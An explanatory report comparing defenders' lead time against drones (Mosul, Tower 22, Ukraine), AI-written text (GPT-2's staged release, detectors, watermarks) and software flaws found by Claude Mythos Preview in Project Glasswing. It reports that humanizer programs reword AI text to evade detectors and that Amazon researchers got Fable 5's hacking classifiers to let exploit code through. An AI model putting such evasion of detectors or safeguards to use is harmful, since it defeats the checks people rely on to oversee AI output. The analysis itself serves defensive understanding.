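After the Cold War, the US Army gave up most of its short-range air defences because American forces had grown used to controlling the sky, according to Small Wars Journal's *America Isn't Ready for a Drone War* (2026). The Army's main early source of knowledge about stopping drones was an annual exercise called Black Dart.

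Black Dart began in 2002 under the Defense Intelligence Agency as a demonstration of what drones could do, and gradually became a test of ways to stop them. According to *Inside Black Dart*, it moved to US Northern Command in 2006 and to the military's joint air and missile defence organisation in 2010. Major Scott Gregg, who directed the 2015 tests, said that "failure is free" there. The Pentagon kept Black Dart secret for more than a decade, according to Breaking Defense's *Uncle Sam wants your ideas for stopping drones* (2015), which mentions the need to keep opponents from learning what the defences could do.

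For years, some of the exercise's successes were against the wrong kind of target, drones far larger than hobby quadcopters. Armed helicopters shot down drones with a heavy machine gun and a modified Hellfire missile, but Breaking Defense notes that these were Outlaws, conventional model aeroplanes with a wingspan of 13.5 feet (about four metres). After a series of incidents, including a drone landing on the White House lawn, the 2015 exercise concentrated on small drones, and participants tested 55 systems.

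The next exercise took place in Florida from 11 to 23 September 2016. Its assessors concluded that American air and missile defences were "not keeping pace" with drones and that better equipment alone would not close the gap, according to a summary on DVIDS, the US military's media service. The following month, the Islamic State killed people with a drone for the first time.

The exercises led to fewer purchases than their findings seemed to call for. The U.S. Army's *Army technologies participate in counter-UAS demonstration* (2016) describes Black Dart as a place where companies and agencies could show equipment at any stage of development. A good demonstration did not oblige anyone to buy. Pettyjohn and Campbell find that by 2025 the Pentagon had invested in counter-drone equipment for nearly a decade, but with "insufficient scale and urgency". They also criticise prototype testing in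 general, because testers often use unrealistic copies of enemy drones, which gives them too much confidence in the results.

A National Academies committee gave the Army a more specific warning. *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018), the public version of the committee's restricted study, noted that the military had often focused on detecting and jamming radio links, while drones were increasingly able to fly without them. The committee also objected to the Army's planning periods, in which the "near term" ran to 2025 and the "mid-term" to 2035, because adversaries were improving their drones at the pace of the consumer electronics industry. It proposed periods of one to two, three to five and six to eight years, and thought that nobody could reliably predict drones further ahead than that.

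### Armed hobby drones around Mosul

In October 2016 a bomb hidden inside an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish soldiers examining it. By January 2017 the group was dropping explosives from quadcopters onto Iraqi troops trying to retake Mosul. An American colonel, Brett Sylvia, told AFP that the munitions were no bigger than a small grenade (*IS using hobby drones to bomb Iraqi forces in Mosul*, 2017).

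General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, later described a day when up to 70 drones flew and the Iraqi offensive almost stopped. American jets controlled the sky far above, but against the drones "our only available response was small arms fire", as Defense News' *SOCOM commander* (2017) quotes him.

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a US Military Academy study, found that the United States and its partners had known the Islamic State's drones were a growing threat, but the group expanded its attacks before the defenders could field countermeasures widely. At its peak in spring 2017, the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. The bombings killed relatively few people but frightened many.

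The Islamic State bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. One drone was bought through an Indian website in August 2016, activated in November, apparently in Britain, and found in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar soon afterwards.

US Special Operations Command worked with a Johns Hopkins University laboratory to turn troops' devices for countering roadside bombs into drone jammers, according to Israel Defense's *US Special Ops Adds 350 Kamikaze Drones to Fight ISIS*. The Pentagon also started a $700 million crash programme. The Chinese manufacturer DJI programmed its drones not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria, although the Islamic State built some drones itself and a good programmer could probably have removed the restriction. In the summer of 2017 American aircraft bombed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who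 ran the drone supply.

By September 2017, reported sightings of the Islamic State's drones had fallen to seven in a month. It is unclear how much of the decline was due to the jammers. The US military believed that the bombing had worked, at least for the time being. The Islamic State had also lost Mosul in July and was losing the rest of its territory. A soldier with a jamming gun had to notice a drone before jamming it, and some people in Mosul said they could neither see nor hear the drones.

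### Why a drone got through at Tower 22

Before dawn on 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*, in The New York Times, gave the first explanation, which was that the base's crew had mistaken it for an American drone that was landing. Later, officials quoted by The Spokesman-Review thought it had flown too low for anyone to detect.

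The Army's investigation supported neither account fully. Stars and Stripes (2025) carried a Washington Post article based on the investigators' report, which gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after 4:00 | The base receives a warning that militias have discussed a drone attack on social media |
| 5:30 | An American drone finishes a surveillance flight |
| 5:31 | The radar shows an unknown object approaching from the south |
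| 5:35 | The drone hits the living quarters |

So the radar had probably detected the drone, but the crew failed to identify it. The crew and its best camera were following the friendly drone. Crew members told investigators they had seen two objects but took them for birds or thought they were too far away to matter. The radar could not distinguish drones from other objects, the crew was exhausted, and the enlisted soldier in charge did not feel free to make important decisions. Nobody ordered the base to take cover, although doing so required no weapon. Investigators judged that the attack was most likely preventable.

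The base also had nothing that could shoot down a drone, only electronic systems meant to disable it or throw it off course. Four months earlier, the Army's Middle East command had refused the base's request for a suitable air defence system. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. The command also refused a request for a better radar. At al-Tanf, an American base 13 miles away in Syria, an air defence system shot down another drone soon after the attack.

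### Jamming and fibre-optic drones in Ukraine

Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves small first-person-view drones, which pilots steer into targets using video from the drone's camera. At first these drones relied on radio, and both sides jammed them. A jammer works if its noise at the drone's receiver is stronger than the pilot's signal. The pilot can change frequency to avoid the noise, much as malware authors change a program to evade a detection signature. The jammer then has to cover more frequencies, and spreading the same power over ten times as many frequencies leaves a tenth of the power for each.

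Russia went further and replaced the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable, several kilometres long, that the drone unrolls behind it. Commands and video travel through the cable, so jamming does not affect them. The Association of Old Crows, a society of electronic warfare specialists, describes the design as a direct response to jamming and dates its first use to spring 2024. CEPA's *A new and more deadly drone on Russia's battlefields* gives the same date and reports that Kyiv did not at first think it needed such drones. Six years earlier, the National Academies' committee had correctly predicted that jamming would lose its value, but it expected the cause to be software that lets drones steer themselves, a much more complex solution than a cable.

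Russian sources say that the best-known fibre-optic drone, the Prince Vandal, first saw combat on 13 August 2024 in Russia's Kursk region, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). Its maker acknowledged that the cable broke in one or two of every ten launches. The company announced mass production in November, when the Ukrainian firm 3DTech was only preparing its first batch, according to UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped?* The drones later helped Russia retake Kursk, The Kyiv Independent reports.

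In March 2025, about a year after fibre-optic drones appeared, neither side had an effective countermeasure, according to Photonics Online (2025). Soldiers were trying shotguns, nets, gun turrets and lasers. Since then, Ukrainian units have also used infrared sensors and microphones to find the drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's fiber-optic drones dodge jamming*. Other drones can cut the cable by flying across it.

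Jammers remained useful in the meantime. A fibre-optic cable adds weight, so the drone carries a smaller warhead and has a shorter range. In October 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv noted that Russian forces there still mostly used radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained fibre-optic operators. Jamming could therefore still stop many drones in that area eighteen months after Russia had found a way around it.

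### Interceptor drones and jet-powered Shaheds

Russia also attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on impact. In December 2025 it launched 5,131 drones of this type, of which 3,065 were armed and the rest were decoys, according to Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Missiles can shoot them down, but at these numbers the cost is ruinous. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) gives these prices:

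| Weapon | Cost per shot | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | Over $3 million | Over 85 times as much |
| NASAMS missile | Slightly over $1 million | About 30 times as much |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 to $5,000 | About a tenth as much |

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, put the average success rate of interceptor drones at 68%, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine started 2026 with record anti-Shahed drone production*. At that rate, the interceptors cost between $4,400 and $7,400 per Shahed destroyed, excluding radars and crews. UNITED24 Media says a Shahed can cost more than $100,000, which would make the exchange even better for Ukraine.

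Ukraine tested interceptor drones in combat in 2025 and produced up to 1,000 a day by early 2026, according to Just Security. In February they accounted for about 30% of the drones Ukraine destroyed and 70% of the Shaheds shot down around Kyiv (Romanenko 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). The overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December to 90% in March, which roughly halved the share of drones getting through (Kossov 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). The defence ministry also credited new air defence systems, so the interceptors do not explain all of the gain. Ukraine's official figures also count decoys and jammed drones, so they do not show what share of the armed drones hit something.

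Russia responded with faster drones. It launched about 350 jet-powered Shaheds in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), and Ukraine's interception rate fell. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate this. Manufacturers then had to develop and mass-produce faster interceptors.

By 30 September Ukraine had stopped a record 84% of the jet drones in one attack, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that the defence depended partly on American satellite services, and that restrictions on these threatened the progress in October. In the last full week of November Ukraine stopped 77% of the jet drones and 91%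 of the others, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). About 255 jet drones and 70 others got through. If Ukraine had stopped 91% of the jet drones too, only about 100 of them would have got through.

The older interceptors therefore still worked against the older drones. They had pushed Russia into using a faster and presumably more expensive drone, which was of some benefit to the defender even though the new drone caused new losses.

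### Attacks and purchases elsewhere

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a jet-powered Shahed hit an American outpost at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six US soldiers and wounding dozens. Army investigators found that it had evaded the defences, according to MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026). Their report will probably conclude that nothing on the site detected the drone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian drone evaded US detection systems in deadly attack in Kuwait*. Soldiers who were there said their superiors had ignored warnings that the port was poorly protected against drones. The investigators recommended no disciplinary action.

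Fibre-optic drones reached Mali by August 2025, apparently with the rebel Azawad Liberation Front, according to Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025). That was less than a year and a half after Russia first used them.

American defences remain scarce. In June 2025 the United States diverted anti-drone rockets meant for Ukraine to its own forces in the Middle East. That November the Army held its first large live test of drone defences around Washington, a five-day event, according to the website Defence Leaders. Three months later Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) still thought the country was running out of time to prepare. In Europe, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, and NATO fighters shot down a few of them. The European Commission then proposed a shared drone defence that would have an initial capability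 by the end of 2026 and be complete a year later.

### Too little buying, or nothing that could have lasted?

One explanation for why Black Dart helped so little is that governments did not buy enough of what they had tested. Mosul fits this well, because the Islamic State flew ordinary quadcopters that relied on radio, and the Americans could adapt jammers they already owned once they tried. Troops at Tower 22 asked for a weapon and a radar and got neither, while a base 13 miles away had a system that worked. Ukraine's gains in early 2026 also came when it made interceptors in very large numbers.

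Others would answer that an opponent who builds with commercial parts will find a way around any defence, so defences bought early would soon have been obsolete. If the Pentagon had bought the weapons that succeeded in the early Black Dart exercises, the troops at Mosul would have had more helicopters with Hellfires. Jammers bought in 2015 would not have worked against a fibre-optic drone in 2024.

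But those jammers would have been useful for nine years before that. How long a defence lasts depends heavily on the opponent. The Islamic State could buy and modify drones, while Russia could also build factories for new types. Jammers would probably have protected many people at Mosul, but a stockpile of them would not have been enough in Ukraine.

The speed of replacement can be put into a rough formula. If a defence stays effective for *a* months before the attacker gets around it, and the defender then needs *d* months to catch up, the defence is up to date for

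a / (a + d)

of the time. Ukraine's interceptors were working well by March 2026, and the jets arrived in large numbers in July, so *a* was about four months. Ukraine's record against the jets came at the end of September, so *d* was about three, and the result is 4/7, or 57%. With the same opponent, an army that took seven years to respond, the length of the US Army's "near term" in 2018, would be up to date less than 5% of the time. The formula treats an outdated defence as worthless, which is too harsh, as the 91% rate against ordinary drones in November makes clear. It still suggests that a large purchase helps for long only if the buyer can repeat it quickly with something different.

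Neither explanation fully accounts for the attack on Tower 22. A better weapon could have helped only if somebody had recognised the object on the radar, and more training would have helped against any kind of drone.

### The dates

| Threat and people at risk | Defenders knew | Countermeasure | First use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed quadcopters, troops around Mosul | Black Dart from 2002; focus on small drones in 2015 | Improvised jammers, around early 2017 | October 2016 | Not fielded in time; harm reduced later |
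| Attack drone, Tower 22 | Attacks in the region from October 2023 | Systems existed, but the base had only jammers | 28 January 2024 | Made but not fielded |
| Fibre-optic drones, Ukrainian troops | General warning in 2018 | Guns, nets and new sensors, all partial | Spring 2024 | No working countermeasure for about a year |
| Propeller-driven Shaheds, Ukrainian cities | 2022 | Interceptor drones in large numbers, early 2026 | 2022 | Harm reduced |
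| Jet-powered Shaheds, Ukrainian cities | Leaders failed to see the mass attacks coming | Faster interceptors, by autumn 2026 | In large numbers from July 2026 | Harm reduced after about three months |
| Jet-powered Shahed, Port Shuaiba | Soldiers had warned of weak defences | None that detected it | 1 March 2026 | No working countermeasure |

Defenders had 14 years of lead time before Mosul, counting from the first Black Dart exercise, but only about 15 months counting from the exercise that concentrated on drones of the size the Islamic State used. Defenders in Ukraine had hardly any, because they usually began work on a countermeasure after the new drone had started killing people.

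## GPT-2: a staged release in 2019 and the detectors built during it

Unlike the defenders in Ukraine, OpenAI tried to start on countermeasures before any attacks. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent English. It held back the full version for nine months while researchers studied how people might misuse it and how to recognise its text.

### What OpenAI feared, and how it released the model

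GPT-2 learned to predict the next word from the text of eight million web pages. Given an opening, it adds one likely word after another. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing messages. People already did this by hand, but a model could make it much cheaper. However, GPT-2 was unreliable. It wrote a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

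OpenAI at first published only a small version of GPT-2, where size means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. According to MIT Technology Review, it did not decide until May to release larger versions in stages.

| Date | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | Technical paper |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Text samples from all four sizes and a simple detector |
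| August 2019 | 774 million | Report on misuse and a model contract for sharing |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | A better detector |

Four research groups could study the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's news stories, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin studied detection, and the University of Oregon studied bias. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the release, summarises the contract with these partners. They reported to OpenAI every four weeks and sent it their papers 30 days before submitting them, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds.

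### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain gave the models the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship and had them write the rest. For each model, 200 people rated how believable, accurate and clear the stories were. On a scale of 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. No respondent suspected that a machine had written the story, though one objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. The small gain from the last step made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, though it could equally have been a reason to regret releasing the 774-million-parameter version.

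The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on propaganda from four extremist ideologies. The resulting models mostly kept to the ideology and vocabulary of their sources. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

### The detectors

OpenAI's simple detector compared how often words and pairs of words appeared in human and machine text. Half the test samples came from each, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. When GPT-2 sampled each word from its full vocabulary, the detector was right 88% of the time on the smallest model's text and 74% on the largest model's. When GPT-2 sampled each word from only the 40 most likely, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%.

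For the November detector, OpenAI adapted RoBERTa, an existing language model for analysing text, and trained it on web pages and GPT-2's output. It was about 95% accurate on the full model's text. Accuracy depended heavily on the training samples. A version trained on text from the 40-word setting was right 99% of the time on such text, but did no better than chance when the same model could choose any word. Training on more varied samples largely solved this, giving 94% to 97% accuracy in every setting OpenAI tested. Detectors trained on a small model's text also did worse on a larger model's text. The samples from all four model sizes, which anyone could download from May, were therefore probably more useful to outside researchers than the small models were.

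Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a fake news generator, Grover, in the same sizes as three of the GPT-2 models. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) reports that Grover was the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy against 73% for the best alternative.

Their explanation starts from the way programs pick words. Very unlikely words tend to derail a text, so many programs exclude them, for example by choosing only from the likeliest words that together make up 96% of the probability. If the model's probabilities match the way people write, a human stays within that range 96% of the time, and the chance of doing so for *n* words in a row is

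0.96^n

The chance that a person writes a text without a single unlikely word is 1.7% for 100 words and about one in 700 million for 500 words. A long text without one is therefore almost certainly a machine's, while a short one is weak evidence. But to find the generator's cut-off for unlikely words, a detector has to rank words much as the generator did, and Grover was best placed to do that.

Zellers and colleagues concluded that developers should release strong generators so that defenders can use them. Keeping their generator, Grover, private would not have stopped a determined attacker, since training the largest version cost about $25,000 in computing. Solaiman and colleagues replied that a release also enables misuse and that no detector is impenetrable. They had also found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did, so a generator may not always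 be the best detector of its own text.

The Grover experiments also gave some support to staged release. When a detector was trained on very few articles from the largest Grover model, adding articles from the next-largest model raised its accuracy from about 50% to about 78%.

### Why 95% accuracy can mean mostly false alarms

Suppose a website receives a million posts a day and a machine wrote 1% of them (both numbers are invented). A detector that classifies 95% of each kind of text correctly would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts. It would also flag 5% of the 990,000 human posts, or 49,500, so 84% of the 59,000 flagged posts would be false alarms.

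In general, if a share *p* of the posts is machine-written, the detector catches a share *c* of these, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of human posts, the share of flags that are correct is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Half the samples OpenAI used to test its detector were machine-written, and at *p* = 50% the formula gives 95%. At *p* = 5% it gives exactly 50%.

OpenAI estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9% accuracy, 91% of the flags in the example would be correct. When OpenAI released the 95% detector, it therefore said that websites should combine it with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as how quickly an account posts or how many accounts share an internet address.

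The Middlebury group suggested that a weak detector could also be used against networks of accounts. The detector it tested missed most of the text from fine-tuned models but almost never mislabelled human writing. If such a detector caught 2% of machine text and wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000 (invented rates), it would flag about 20 of a network's 1,000 machine-written messages, compared with an average of 0.1 in 1,000 human-written ones. Twenty flags would be strong evidence against the network, but weak evidence about any single post.

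### Replication and early misuse

OpenAI expected that other researchers could copy GPT-2 and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy of the full model but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that replication was feasible. The public therefore had a substitute more than two months before OpenAI released the full model.

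OpenAI watched forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no code or working tools. Those involved knew little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, so the warning had drawn attention to the idea. They could not observe skilled criminals or spy services, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

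The delay probably explains little of this calm. Substitutes had been public since August, and it was still hard to get convincing messages out of GPT-2 without a person checking them.

### Detection after GPT-2

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving anyone with a browser access to a much better text generator than GPT-2. Two months later, the company released a new detector trained on text from many models. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, although it was significantly more reliable than the 2019 detector on text from recent models. On the invented website, about 3% of its flags would have been correct. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

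Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested a 2019-type detector, RoBERTa trained on GPT-2's output, on text from four recent models. In most categories it performed close to chance, and it labelled about 90% of human passages as AI-written even at its strictest setting. The commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors, and its rivals GPTZero and Originality.ai did well on longer texts. Unaltered AI text could therefore be detected well by then, but with different tools from the 2019 type.

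Later tests partly confirm this. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on a sample from new models. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both also rarely flagged university applications from before ChatGPT. Free detectors are weaker. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Shill and Nandi set nine of them to flag 1% of human texts, and the detectors caught between 21% and 74% of machine texts. Small edits to human writing made some of these detectors wrongly flag it far more often. The false-alarm rate may also exceed 1% in practice, since *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports higher rates on real web pages than on the test texts used to set the threshold.

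Detectors vary in how well they work on new models. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one of OpenAI's GPT models often work on other GPT models. But in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), a detector trained on one collection of texts missed 23% of GPT-5.2's output. A detector trained on another collection missed 3% of it but did badly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

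Rewriting is a bigger problem for detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which two well-known free detectors caught 91% to 94% of text straight from a model, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Companies also sell "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to avoid detection. In 2025 one humanizer made GPTZero miss half or more of the AI text in most categories, while Pangram still performed well. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a different humanizer cut Pangram's average score to 0.03 or 0.04 out of 1.

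### Watermarking

When it withdrew its classifier, OpenAI said it was researching ways to establish where a text came from. One such method is watermarking, in which the developer builds a hidden statistical pattern into the text as the model writes it. For example, the developer can use a secret key to split the vocabulary in half differently for each word, and make the model slightly favour one half. A person who does not know the key chooses words from the favoured half about 50% of the time. If the model does so 70% of the time, a 200-word text contains about 140 favoured words, which a human would reach by chance less than once in 100 million texts.

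False alarms are therefore much rarer than with detectors that judge style, and the method keeps working as models write better. But it works only if the developer adds a watermark, as Google did for text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. OpenAI could not have enforced one on GPT-2 after letting people download it. Rewording a text also weakens the pattern, because the new words no longer follow the key.

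### Was the delay worthwhile?

Many language researchers objected to OpenAI withholding the full GPT-2 model. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), academics reacted largely negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. VentureBeat pointed out that others could not fully verify the results without the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld it, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

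Supporters cared more about the precedent. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models. Other developers did become more cautious. The Grover group released its model in steps, and the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report, wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some experts still recommended staged release. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 follows a similar idea. But as a warning, Solaiman also noted that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

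*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that researchers can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. OpenAI chose its own partners and could block their papers, although its report includes findings that were awkward for the company, such as Middlebury's.

GPT-2 did little visible harm, as critics of the staged release said, but the fear of easily produced fake text was reasonable and mainly premature. It is harder to argue that the delay helped defenders, because the detector OpenAI built during it was useless against the models that later made such text common.

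### The dates

| Threat and people at risk | Defenders knew | Countermeasure | First use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's text, websites and readers | February 2019 | Simple detector, May 2019; 95% detector, November 2019 | No known large-scale misuse by November 2019 | Largely untested |
| ChatGPT's text, teachers and websites | General warning from February 2019 | OpenAI's detector, January 2023, which caught 26% | From November 2022 | No working countermeasure at first |
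| Unaltered text from recent models | The same | Good commercial detectors, by 2025 | Already common | Harm reduced for those who use them |
| Text reworded to avoid detection | 2019 | None that works reliably | Already common | No working countermeasure |

OpenAI released its best detector on the same day as the full model, so defenders had no time to deploy it first. They then had three more years before ChatGPT made fluent machine text available to everyone. When schools began to need a detector, OpenAI's own still caught only about a quarter of such text.

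## Project Glasswing: restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

From 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave its partners in Project Glasswing restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable tool. OpenAI's partners in 2019 had instead studied how people might misuse GPT-2. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on open-source software. By November its models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws there, and maintainers had fixed a few hundred.

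### The model and its users

Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. In the weeks before the launch, the company used the model to find thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

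Anthropic chose these examples, but outside testers also found the model capable. Anthropic reported in May that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in model credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for use of the model but not for volunteers' time, which soon proved scarcer.

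On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not publish their names, but sources told CyberScoop that the cloud security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik were among them (*Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*).

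### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the launch. By that measure, the first partners had a nine-week head start and the organisations invited in June had one week. Some of the first partners had also used the model for a few weeks before the announcement.

But Anthropic equipped the public model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers. These are separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking and a few other subjects and pass them to a weaker model. Partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards, so they kept their advantage over attackers after the release, provided the safeguards worked.

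Doubts about the safeguards arose within three days, after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

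The head start was about twelve weeks if counted to that date, but the order also cut off the defenders' access to Mythos 5. Some American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners at the end of the month.

The more important date is when attackers get a comparable model without safeguards. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) predicted that many other developers would have such models within six to twelve months, which means between December 2026 and June 2027, or 34 to 60 weeks after the launch.

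In October Anthropic replaced its single list of trusted users with three tiers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of 50 attack tasks on another model, Claude Opus 5.5. For users outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 tasks at the first request. They stopped 46 for users in the lowest tier and none for authorised attack testers. The model completed 34 of the tasks for those testers.

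### From candidate to patch

A flaw that Claude finds in open-source software starts as a candidate, which may be only a crash or a hypothesis. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. The maintainers write a patch if they agree that there is a problem. Some maintainers have asked for everything at once, so Anthropic sends them unchecked candidates.

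By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity. Across all severities, it had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had fixed 97. The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard for the programme (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Early period, to about 22 May | 2 November |
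|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those Claude rated serious) | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%. Anthropic had explained the low share in May by saying that most reports were recent, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and maintainers already had too much to do. The first reason still applied in November. The security researcher Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated that only 9.8% of 26,153 findings, or about 2,560, had reached maintainers by early September. Roughly half of the 5,087 reports were therefore less than two months old and still within Anthropic's 90-day disclosure period. Unpatched reported flaws had tripled since May, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

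The checking stage is even further behind. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 8 October it had more than 29,000 candidates, had reviewed about 6,000 and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By 2 November it had roughly 9,000 more candidates and had reviewed 400 more.

Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws by then, but the security firms had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. The other 4,147 include duplicates and flaws that maintainers already knew about, but many are real flaws that Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report. For those flaws, only Anthropic and its reviewers have early access, and they cannot release a patch without the maintainers, who do not know the flaws exist.

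### Why Anthropic counts 629 fixes and VulnCheck 217

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and employs Garrity, who has followed Glasswing since April.

Anthropic counts 629 flaws that were patched after it reported them, whether or not the maintainer replied. Garrity counted the 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two and found that the 217 are part of the 629. The other 412 are probably patched flaws that the ledger does not yet show as fixed. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in large batches, and names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends, usually weeks after the patch.

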